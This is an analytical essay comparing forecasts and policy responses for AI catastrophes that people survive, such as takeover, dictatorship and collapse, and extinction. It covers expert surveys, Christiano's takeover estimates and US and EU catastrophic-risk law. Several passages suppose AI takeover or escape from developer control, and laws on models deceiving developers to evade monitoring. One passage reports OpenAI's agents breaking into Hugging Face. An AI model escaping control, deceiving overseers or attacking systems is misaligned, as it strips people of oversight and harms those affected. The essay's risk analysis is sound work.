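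All of those forecasts predate the AI systems of 2026. FRI now runs a continuing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose ninth round closed in June 2026. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert's chance of AI killing more than 10% of people depends heavily on how fast AI improves:

| If AI progress by 2030 is | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
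|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work. The round had no question on extinction, so it can't show whether the experts' split between extinction and survival has changed since 2022.

Combining the two rows into a single estimate would be useful, but it requires the probability of each scenario. In LEAP, the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that events had most closely matched the rapid scenario. That is a prediction about how opinion will divide, and someone could make it while being nearly certain that progress would be slow. LEAP first seemed to report the 23% as the probability of rapid progress, but Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* corrected the description after critics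 objected.

The panel's closest question to permanent rule by a few was about how many of the ten largest economies will be authoritarian in 2040. China and Russia already are, according to the Economist Intelligence Unit's index. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will be authoritarian by then. Without assuming rapid progress, the median expert expects the number to stay about the same. Democracies that turn authoritarian can recover, so such a change would be at most a step towards permanent rule by a few.

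Experts give much higher probabilities when the threshold for harm is lower. In the same round, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, over three rounds, about 24 kinds of risk. They judged that, if society carried on as usual, 18 of the 24 had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The 1% in the LEAP table is for a much higher threshold of about 800 million deaths, whereas a catastrophe in this study could mean a million deaths, or $100 billion in losses with no deaths. The experts also listed power centralisation among the five most severe harms, so they weren't thinking only of events with a high death toll.

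The three imagined futures show how much depends on the definition.

| What the question asks about | Managed world | Ruled world | Broken world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment (AI Impacts) | Counts | Probably counts, though some humans still rule | Unclear, and only if it is permanent |
| Extinction or unrecoverable collapse (FRI, 2023) | Does not count | Does not count | Counts only if it lasts a million years |
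| More than 10% of people dead within five years (FRI, 2022 and 2026) | Does not count | Counts only if seizing power killed that many | Counts if deaths pass about 800 million |
| A million deaths or $100 billion lost (*Prioritization of Risks*) | Might not count | Might not count | Counts |

None of these questions is specifically about enslavement. AI systems could force millions of people to work in mines without meeting FRI's thresholds, and a respondent to the AI Impacts survey would have to count that as disempowerment. The closest thing to a forecast of a permanent human dictatorship is still the handful of individual guesses from Caplan, 80,000 Hours and others.

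### Christiano's overlapping estimates

Paul Christiano, who thinks AIs might spare people because doing so would take so few of their resources, gave one of the more detailed sets of estimates in 2023. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He put the chance that most people die within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete at 20%, and the chance that humanity somehow irreversibly damages its future within those ten years at 46%.

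The three figures overlap, so adding them would count some futures two or three times. Christiano's own breakdown allows us to separate them:

| | Most people die | Most people live | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 11% | 11% | 22% |
| No AI takeover | 9% | 15% | 24% |
| Total | 20% | 26% | 46% |

More than half of the 46% therefore consists of futures in which most people live. The managed world belongs in the top right. The ruled world belongs in the same column, in the "No AI takeover" row, where Christiano also puts people making unwise permanent commitments or driving themselves mad during a period of very fast change. The left-hand column includes futures short of extinction, because "most people" means more than half. His estimate of the chance of extinction within the ten years therefore can't be above 20% and is presumably lower.

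Christiano set a ten-year limit for the deaths and the damage, but not for the takeover. His 22% chance of takeover combines a 15% chance that AI systems built by people take over with a 7% chance that those systems don't, but the smarter AI they build eventually does. When a reader asked about the missing limit, he said that nearly all of the takeover risk falls within the ten years. The table assumes that all of it does. Another reader calculated that if there were a further 3% chance that a takeover killed most people after the ten years were up, the share of takeovers that kill most people would rise from 50% to 64%.

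Christiano's ten-year period also starts whenever someone builds powerful AI, which might be in 2028 or 2060, so his numbers can't be compared directly with forecasts for 2100.

Christiano asked readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 50% one day and 33% or 66% the next. He said only the 15% estimate had much to do with his job, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that. It accounts for people's efforts to prevent a takeover, and without those efforts he would raise it to about 50%.

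Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano now thinks there is a real chance people will lose control of AI very soon, with disastrous, irreversible results. This sounds more urgent than his 2023 post, but without a number it is hard to say how much his view has changed. Although the headline is about extinction, Christiano was talking about loss of control, and in 2023 he thought half of all takeovers would leave most people alive.

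A few others have given enough numbers to make the same comparison. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research puts an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35% and mostly agrees with his colleague Greenblatt, who thinks a takeover has about a 25% chance of ending in extinction. Together these imply

0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 9%

for a takeover that ends in extinction, and about 26% for one that leaves survivors.

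One of Christiano's readers similarly contrasted their own estimates with those of Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. By the reader's account, Buterin put doom at about 12% and extinction by 2050 at 9% or more, so extinction by 2050 made up at least three-quarters of his probability of doom. The reader put doom at 60% and extinction by 2050 at 10%. The two gave almost the same chance of extinction by 2050, although their figures for doom differed fivefold. The comparison is imperfect because the reader's 60% may include extinction after 2050.

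### Leading questions and selected respondents

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 AI Impacts survey after reading its questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of them come from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task. Reading a question that mentions extinction may make extinction seem more likely.

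AI Impacts replies that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before extinction came up. It also found that respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%. This is good evidence that the result did not come from people who were already worried about AI. It is a weaker answer to Dietterich, because a leading question is most likely to influence people who have hardly thought about the subject.

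Phrasing can greatly affect the survey's results. In 2023, researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for the automation of every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites this 69-year gap as an example of a framing effect. The gap was still 56 years in the newest round. Since two similar questions about jobs can produce answers this far apart, the difference between a 5% and a 10% chance of catastrophe shouldn't carry much weight.

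Selection bias is a separate problem. About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part in 2023, and about 10% in the newest round. AI Impacts tried to limit this bias in 2023 by keeping the topic vague in its invitations and paying people to respond. Only about a tenth of respondents reported a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The remaining bias may even make the estimated risk too low, because people who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond, and those who did gave higher estimates. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies now publish less in the venues where AI Impacts finds names.

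Other surveys polled much more heavily selected groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes people at Harvard who chose to attend an event on the subject. Before the event, their mean answer to a version of the AI Impacts question was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers. The summit respondents were mostly people whose work is to reduce these risks. One critic complained that the organisers invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, gave them memos by its leading advocates, and then polled them. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos, but this doesn't address how the invitees were chosen. The summit's 25% shows what people who work on reducing these risks believe, but it is nearly useless as a measure of expert opinion in general.

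Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what concerned them most, without mentioning extinction. Portfolio reports that only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This seriously challenges any claim that AI researchers are preoccupied with human extinction. It doesn't contradict the AI Impacts figures, because someone who believes there is a 10% chance of catastrophe this century can still worry more about fake videos this year. The survey appears to be the one by O'Donovan and colleagues, which had a response rate of 4%. AI Impacts considers that study's methods worse than its own in most respects, though it has an obvious interest in the comparison.

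### Forecasts that nobody can check

Even a perfectly representative sample of experts would be guessing, because nobody has a record of predicting the end of civilisation. Superforecasters earn their title by answering questions that are settled within a few years. People who rarely use probabilities may also write 5% when they mean "very unlikely, but I can't rule it out". If they meant one in ten thousand, the medians would be far too high.

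The sceptics in FRI's 2023 project distrusted long theoretical arguments and tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The worried group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. FRI found that learning the answer to one of the best cruxes would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. But the sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds, and they made their forecasts three years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Asking the same 22 people again would show whether their forecasts have changed.

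Most of FRI's cruxes will have answers by 2030, and one group may turn out to have understood the near future better. FRI isn't sure how much more that should lead people to trust that group's forecasts for 2100.

Forecasts of outcomes with survivors can also be harder to resolve. Whether AI causes extinction has a definite answer, even if nobody would be left to score the forecasts. But people living under AI systems or a dictator in 2100 would not know whether their situation was permanent, so they couldn't say whether a forecast of "permanent disempowerment" had come true. A panel could instead ask about things people could observe, such as whether any government had managed to shut down its most powerful AI systems in the past ten years. LEAP's question about authoritarian states works this way, since anyone will be able to look up the index in 2040.

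## Should policy give these outcomes as much weight as extinction?

Governments that worry about AI have to divide money and political effort between preventing human extinction and preventing disasters that people would survive. The right division depends partly on how much it matters morally that future generations exist and live well.

### Parfit's comparison

The best-known argument for putting extinction first comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone, which nearly everybody would rank in that order from best to worst. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, because only extinction also prevents all the generations that could have followed. He expected most people to hold the opposite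 view.

The last 1% of today's population is about 80 million people, so the argument depends almost entirely on those later generations. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, quote what Bostrom considers a conservative estimate, that the future could hold at least 10^16 human lives of normal length. That is more than a million times the number of people alive now. If each of those lives counts as much as a present one, then reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth

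10^16 × 10^−6 = 10^10

lives, or 10 billion, which is more than everyone now alive. On this reckoning, a disaster from which humanity recovers matters far less than extinction, even if it kills billions.

This is a good reason to rank extinction above recoverable disasters, but not above permanent ones. Parfit's war that kills 99% of people seems so much better than extinction only if the survivors eventually rebuild. If they never did, most of the 10^16 future lives would still be lost. Under a permanent dictatorship, all those people might still live, but their lives could be miserable.

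David Scott Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal who also runs the non-profit Evitable, makes a more direct case. In a January 2026 response to a survey about how people could become more resilient as AI changes society, he objected that the questions took humanity's survival for granted and wrote that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct" (Krueger, 2026). He wants an international ban on developing more powerful AI systems.

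Preparing for a collapse with food stores and spare generators would be wasted only if everyone died, so the argument against it is weaker the less likely extinction is. Extinction would make hospitals useless too, and nobody proposes closing them because of that risk. Krueger thinks humanity's complete disempowerment and extinction could be more likely than not, which makes his ranking easier to understand. The ban he wants would also reduce the risk of an AI takeover that leaves people alive, so someone mainly worried about the managed world could support it too.

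### Do most people agree with Parfit?

Schubert and his co-authors tested Parfit's guess about public opinion. They asked participants to rank, from best to worst, no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%. They chose 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery seem more plausible. Participants who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% or between 80% and 100%. Those who chose the second difference judged extinction to be "uniquely bad".

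Other participants saw one of four altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences and a statement that humanity could recover if some people survived. In the last, unless everyone died, humanity would go on to a very long future without war, crime or depression.

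| Share who judged extinction uniquely bad | British public | American public | Oxford students | People who prioritise existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about what most people would say. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims' suffering and overlook the long term unless reminded of it. The zebra and sterility versions were meant to weaken that focus, and both raised the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad, although the effect of the sterility version among Americans was not statistically significant. People who scored higher on a test of careful thinking were also more likely to agree with Parfit.

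Participants in the version that produced the 77% knew that the survivors would recover and that life would become wonderful. No government can know either, so the result doesn't support putting extinction first in practice. The basic version left recovery open, and some people may have assumed that a world with 80% dead would never recover, in which case it would be reasonable to judge extinction only a little worse. None of the versions included a comparison between extinction and a permanent disaster that leaves survivors, so the experiments provide almost no evidence about how the public would rank the ruled world.

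Newer surveys suggest that even people who consider extinction very bad do not want it to dominate policy. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), 63% of one American sample agreed that reducing extinction risk should be society's very highest priority. But when another sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, ahead of only transport and car crashes and behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

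Americans in the first sample gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of extinction this century, and said the chance would have to be 30% for preventing it to be the top priority. To try to change this, the researchers first asked some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but it didn't change how participants ranked extinction against other issues. A short course on multiplying the probability of an event by how bad it would be didn't change the ranking either.

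Coleman and colleagues collected these answers between 2022 and 2024, so the AI incidents of 2026 could have changed opinions since. The researchers suggest that future studies compare extinction with catastrophes that humanity would survive. For now, the surveys show that a democratic government that put preventing extinction above everything else would probably struggle to keep voters' support.

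### When survival might be as bad as extinction

Greaves points out that philosophers disagree about whether early extinction would be enormously bad. It would be on the total view, which adds up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. "Person-affecting" views, roughly, ask whether an outcome is worse for particular people, and the answer is less clear on these views because people who never exist cannot miss anything. Some people give much more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness, and others think humanity harms animals so much that its disappearance would be an improvement. People who hold these views could still regard a permanent totalitarian regime as a catastrophe, because its victims would exist and suffer.

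The moral case against permanent dictatorship is therefore less dependent on one theory than the case for putting extinction first. Even on the total view, a dictatorship could be worse than extinction if its subjects' lives contained more bad than good. Whether they do depends on how heavily we weigh the bad. The philosopher William MacAskill mentions in a footnote to *Better Futures* (2025) that his own draft work gives bads such as suffering about four to ten times as much weight as goods. A life with two units of happiness for every unit of suffering would then count as

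2 − (4 × 1) = −2

even at the low end of that range. A population of billions living like that for thousands of years would be far worse than an empty planet. MacAskill nevertheless suspects that making good futures better is generally a higher priority than preventing astronomical suffering, partly because he expects futures to miss out on good things more often than they contain terrible ones.

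The weight each outcome deserves also depends on its probability. Most forecasters who estimate extinction separately from other AI catastrophes expect a catastrophe to leave survivors, so a policy aimed only at extinction could leave most of the risk unaddressed.

### MacAskill's case for better futures

MacAskill's main argument is that avoiding catastrophe isn't enough. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, separates "Surviving", the chance that humanity avoids a future with almost no value, from "Flourishing", the value of the future if it does. He measures Flourishing as a percentage of the best future that humanity could realistically reach. In his example, Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is only 10%. Removing all the risk to survival would add

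0.20 × 0.10 = 2%

of the value of the best future, while making every surviving future as good as possible would add

0.80 × 0.90 = 72%

which is 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk to survival altogether.

MacAskill counts permanent disempowerment as a failure to survive, so this isn't simply a comparison of dystopia with extinction. Some dystopias still count as survival, though. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement to the series published by the research organisation Forethought, counts a future as nearly worthless only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. A permanent dictatorship worth 2% of the best future would therefore count as surviving with very little flourishing. MacAskill accordingly lists preventing concentrations of human power among the promising ways to improve Flourishing.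 According to the supplement, very few people work on preventing AI-enabled military coups.

The supplement adds that a world somebody has to rescue from extinction is probably in bad shape in other ways. Suppose a well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and would achieve 19% of the best future, while a badly run world has a 38% risk and would achieve 1%. If the two are equally likely, average Flourishing is 10%. But a catastrophe that somebody only just prevents is 19 times as likely to have threatened the badly run world, so the average value of a rescued future is

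0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%

and preventing extinction is worth only about a fifth of what it first seemed. The figures are invented, and the same reasoning might count against work on dictatorship, since a country that only just avoids an AI coup is probably badly run too.

The factor of 36 depends mostly on a low estimate of Flourishing. If *S* is Surviving and *F* is Flourishing, the ratio between the two gains is

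*S* × (1 − *F*) ÷ [*F* × (1 − *S*)]

If both are 80%, the ratio is 1. MacAskill's 10% reflects his view that a world which had solved today's obvious problems might still be worth only a tiny fraction of the best possible future. Someone who thinks a free, prosperous and peaceful society is nearly as good as possible would give Flourishing a much higher figure and see little or no advantage in working on it, but could still regard a permanent dictatorship as a terrible loss.

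MacAskill thinks tractability is the strongest objection to his view. A company or a single country can fund research that makes AI safer, but settling who may control AI or how societies make collective decisions often requires agreement between many governments. He therefore claims only that the two kinds of work are "in the same ballpark", which seems to be about all the argument can support. But he gives some reason to think early work could have lasting effects. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* sets out his view that about a third of the variance in the future's value will disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or disempowerment by AI. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists a global concentration of power among the possible causes, although he isn't very confident that such events will happen.

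### What present lives already justify

A government can avoid many of these disputes by considering only the people it already has a duty to protect. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that the benefit to those people alone would justify spending far more on prevention than governments do now. They estimate that a package of American measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume it would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points.

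American agencies already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death, based on what people will pay to be safer. The lowest figure Shulman and Thornley use is $7 million for each life that a policy saves on average. In a catastrophe that killed 5 billion out of fewer than 9 billion people, each American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying. The package would therefore save about 181,500 American lives on average, worth $1.27 trillion. Because the benefits come later, they apply a discount of 7% a year for ten years:

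$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 ≈ $646 billion

The package passes the test by a wide margin, even without counting anyone outside the United States. About 80% of the life-years it saves would go to Americans already alive. Shulman and Thornley believe a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost even with the other cautious assumptions.

The weak point is the reduction in risk, a judgement nobody can check against past catastrophes. They put the risk of such a catastrophe at about 1.85% over the next decade, so a reduction of 0.1 percentage points is roughly a twentieth of it. But more than half of that risk comes from Ord's 10% estimate for existential catastrophe from AI this century, which includes dystopias that most people survive. Some of the outcomes he counts may not kill 5 billion people, so the package might have to remove more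 than a twentieth of the deadly risk to achieve that reduction.

Shulman and Thornley object to basing policy on reasoning like Parfit's because it "overshoots". If losing future generations is overwhelmingly bad, a government should demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for minuscule reductions in the risk of extinction. For example, it might cut pensions and medical care to build underground colonies, which voters would not tolerate for long. A government could give future generations some extra weight without going so far, but the most extreme version of the argument sets no obvious limit on these sacrifices.

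They also expect ordinary cost-benefit analysis to reduce existential risk by almost as much as a policy devoted to the distant future. Many of the best measures would save lives in the near term anyway, and there is less risk left for each extra measure to remove. If an engineered disease has a 10% chance of starting to spread and then a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories that halve the first chance would reduce that risk by 0.5 percentage points. If a detection system had already halved the second chance, safer laboratories would reduce the risk by only 0.25 points.

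The analysis leaves out measures that help distant generations but save few lives now, such as refuges from which a small group could rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley suggest funding these based on what citizens would be willing to pay for moral reasons. An average of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion annually, enough for extensive refuges.

Counting deaths works less well for outcomes with survivors, because it gives almost no weight to a dictatorship that takes power without killing many people, even though people now alive would lose their freedom. Governments accept many deaths in wars to prevent foreign conquest, so they clearly value more than survival. Governments could ask citizens how much they would pay to reduce the risk of permanent dictatorship, as Shulman and Thornley propose for refuges. The answers would be rough, but better than implicitly valuing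 that reduction at zero.

A collapse also counts in the calculation, but each percentage point of risk carries less weight than it does for extinction. If a collapse would kill a fifth of Americans, reducing its probability by 0.1 percentage points would save 66,000 lives on average. On the same cautious assumptions, this is worth about $235 billion, so a $400 billion package that did nothing else would fail the cost-benefit test. The package would pass comfortably if it reduced the probability by 0.5 percentage points, which may be easier when the danger is more likely to begin with.

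### One set of risks, measured in different ways

Suppose a government faces a 2% chance of extinction, a 4% chance of a permanent world dictatorship, and a 10% chance of a collapse that kills a fifth of the world's 8 billion people. These figures are invented. Multiplying each chance by the number of deaths gives

extinction: 0.02 × 8 billion = 160 million

collapse: 0.10 × 1.6 billion = 160 million

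Extinction and collapse therefore have exactly the same expected deaths. If the dictators take power without much killing, the dictatorship hardly registers.

On the long-term view, the government multiplies the chance of each catastrophe by the share of the future's value it would destroy. Extinction would destroy all of it, so the expected loss is 2%. For simplicity, suppose a collapse would destroy all of it if people never recover and none if they do.

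| Outcome | Chance | Expected deaths | Expected loss of the future's value | Equals extinction's 2% if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 2% | 160 million | 2% | – |
| Permanent dictatorship | 4% | Few | 4% × share of value destroyed | it destroys half the value |
| Collapse | 10% | 160 million | 10% × chance it is never reversed | one in five is never reversed |

The dictatorship could easily reach or exceed that level. If it destroyed 90% of the future's value, the expected loss would be 3.6%. If it made the future worse than nothing, with half as much negative value as the original future had positive value, the loss would be 150% and the expected loss would be 6%, three times that of extinction. But a dictatorship that kept people healthy and fairly content might destroy only 10% of the value, for an expected loss of 0.4%.

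The collapse is less likely to match extinction on this measure. Survivors who keep their books, tools and seeds have a good chance of rebuilding, so a one-in-five chance that a collapse is permanent seems pessimistic. If the chance were one in a hundred, the expected loss would be only 0.1%. The broken world therefore deserves about as much weight as extinction for the sake of people now alive, but probably much less for the sake of the distant future. Roughly the reverse is true of the ruled world, unless the government also counts the freedom of people now alive.

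Equal losses would still not justify equal spending, because one risk may be easier to reduce. For example, the same budget might reduce the chance of extinction from 2% to 1.9%, saving 8 million expected lives, or the chance of collapse from 10% to 9%, saving 16 million.

### Do the odds of surviving a takeover matter?

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt says the expected death toll of an AI takeover should hardly change what anyone does. He thinks it also makes little difference to those decisions whether the chance of extinction after a takeover is 10% or 90%, because even without extinction, people would be disempowered and the future would probably be much less good.

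This argument is convincing for work that prevents takeovers. If a safety programme reduces the chance of a takeover by one percentage point, it saves 20 million expected lives if a takeover would kill 25% of people on average, and 72 million if it would kill 90%. With Shulman and Thornley's cautious values, the benefit to Americans alone is about $2.9 trillion in the first case and $10.6 trillion in the second. A $400 billion programme would be worth funding in either case, and the same research would prevent both kinds of takeover.

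The odds that people would survive an AI takeover matter more for measures that might fail to prevent one but could make it less deadly. Such measures are worth much more if survival is a realistic possibility. Greenblatt notes that some interventions could reduce the deaths from failed attempts to seize power, even if AI systems eventually took over.

His claim is explicitly about misaligned AI, and it works less well for human dictatorship. Making AI systems obedient helps prevent an AI takeover but doesn't stop a dictator from using them. If dictatorship is a large part of the danger, policy also has to limit who can command the systems. For example, *How to make the future better* proposes widening the range of military AI suppliers and restricting the use of AI to assist coups, neither of which would do much to align a superintelligence.

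The odds of surviving an AI takeover can also affect how much risk of dictatorship is worth accepting to prevent it. Most people would rather live under a dictator than have a takeover kill everyone, but many might prefer a takeover that led to something like the managed world, particularly if the dictator was cruel.

The number of survivors affects both how bad a collapse is and what would help. If hundreds of millions of people were likely to survive in many different places, a refuge for a few thousand would add little, and the money might do more good if spent on seed stores or spare parts for water pumps. If the collapse might leave only scattered groups who could die out, the refuge could determine whether civilisation ever returned.

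## Which laws and measures cover these outcomes, and where do they conflict?

Three American states and the European Union have written rules about catastrophic risk from the most advanced AI. The rules are most useful against sudden disasters that kill people or destroy property. They offer much less protection against a government using AI against its own voters, or against AI gradually making workers unnecessary to the economy.

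### One definition in three states

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, then signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. That law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its main duties start a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a template.

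They define "catastrophic risk" in almost the same words. In the Californian text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, it is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to destroying or damaging property worth more than $1 billion. The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of these things:

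- It provides expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and the act is either a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers of these models must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk if their revenue is above $500 million a year. All three exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government".

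A separate definition covers the incidents that developers must report. They must report harm caused by a catastrophic risk, and any injury or death that results from a developer losing control of a model or an outsider stealing it. They must also report when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report in California, and 72 hours under the New York State Senate (2026) text and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

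An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee shows that lawmakers narrowed some of these categories to incidents that cause harm, so those categories exclude near misses. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody is known to have been hurt. On a plain reading, California's law would have required a report only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in the sense the law describes, and lawyers could dispute whether they did.

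Illinois also requires yearly independent audits from 2028. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the findings. But the audit checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

### Europe's wider list

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI dates from July 2025. Its chairs, in a statement on a site run by the Future of Life Institute, describe it as a voluntary way for companies to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter concerns "systemic risk" and doesn't start from a number of deaths or a dollar amount.

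CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that companies must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives examples, including threats to critical sectors and harms to democratic processes. For each risk they identify, companies must work out how the harm might happen.

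This covers far more than the American definition but leaves more to each company's judgement. The code applies to companies that provide the models, not to the systems other people build with them (European Commission, 2025).

### Three test cases

The American laws would cover a cyberattack that stops a city's payments only in some circumstances. The conduct qualifies if an AI agent carried out the attack without supervision. It probably doesn't qualify if a criminal directed the same model step by step, because the laws cover expert help with weapons of mass destruction but not with hacking.

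The damage must also be large enough. Suppose that two million residents each spend $50 a day electronically and the outage lasts three days:

2,000,000 × $50 × 3 = $300 million

That is well below the $1 billion threshold. Much of the spending would just happen later, and a court might not treat a delayed sale as lost property. A fall in the bank's share price wouldn't count toward the threshold, because the laws exclude losses in equity value. The attack could still qualify if hospitals failed and more than 50 people were seriously hurt.

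Under the EU code, companies must always assess a model's cyber capabilities, so the code covers the danger in advance, whoever directs the model. The reporting rules are less certain to apply. According to the law firm BCLP, companies have two days to report a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. An outage that engineers fixed in three days might not count as irreversible.

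**A government uses AI to end elections.** The American definition barely covers this. A president could use AI to audit opponents, disqualify candidates and postpone a vote without killing anyone or damaging property. Humans would supervise the system, and it would do what its users wanted. Cancelling the election might be unlawful, but many of the steps towards it could be lawful federal activity, which the laws exclude. New York and Illinois also define a developer as a nongovernmental person or organisation, so their laws wouldn't cover a government that trained its own model. CalMatters (2025) notes that California's law doesn't apply to systems that governments use to profile people or score them for fraud.

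The EU code does better because, under it, a company should consider harm to democratic processes before releasing a model. But the code gives nobody the power to stop a government that already has a model.

The American laws offer some unintended protection against a coup by company insiders. Large developers must describe how they protect unreleased models from unauthorised changes by "internal or external parties", which includes an employee who secretly trains a model to be loyal to one person. Illinois also protects employees who report violations, but its new protections cover only staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

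The American laws don't cover a slow loss of jobs and public revenue, even if it eventually causes a state to collapse, because it involves no single incident, escaped model or property damage. The European categories are broad enough for a company to include this danger, but no single company causes it, and each could reasonably say that its own model had replaced only a small share of the workers.

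| Case | California, New York and Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack stops payments | Covered if the AI acted without supervision or escaped control, and the harm was large enough | Covered as a cyber risk |
| A government ends elections | Not covered, unless the method itself meets the definition | Companies should assess it, but the code does not bind the government |
| Jobs and revenue slowly disappear | Not covered | Arguably covered as a risk to society |

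These gaps may last for years. From January 2027, California's technology department will recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developer, but its review won't cover the definition of catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois require wider reviews, with the first due in 2028 and 2029.

### The companies' own categories

AI companies also publish policies on which dangers they test for and how they will respond. In his Windows on Theory essay, Barak cites the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples that address catastrophic misuse, particularly cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

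The categories differ between companies and change often. OpenAI's April 2025 version tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that can improve itself. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version included weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, and systems that might undermine human control. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 around chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research.

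The payments attack fits the cyber categories in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies. It fits Anthropic's policy best if the model itself commits the sabotage. These policies depend mostly on what a model can do, so a company may have to add safeguards even if the likely damage is below $1 billion.

None of these categories specifically covers a government that ends elections. Google DeepMind's manipulation category might apply if AI deceived voters, but not if it audited the opposition. Anthropic instead addresses this in Claude's Constitution, which describes how its models should behave. Barak calls its section on concentrations of power thoughtful, but a government that dislikes one model's refusals can buy another model, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed.

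None of the three lists includes the slow loss of jobs. That is partly reasonable, because a company can delay a dangerous model but can't run a country's tax system.

### Measures for disasters that people survive

Sienicki and Sienicki suggest judging a safeguard by the step it interrupts between an AI failure and a permanent loss. They add that blocking one path may leave others open, and that several safeguards can share a weakness. For example, if a recovery plan is stored in a data centre, one attack could destroy both the plan and the services it was supposed to restore.

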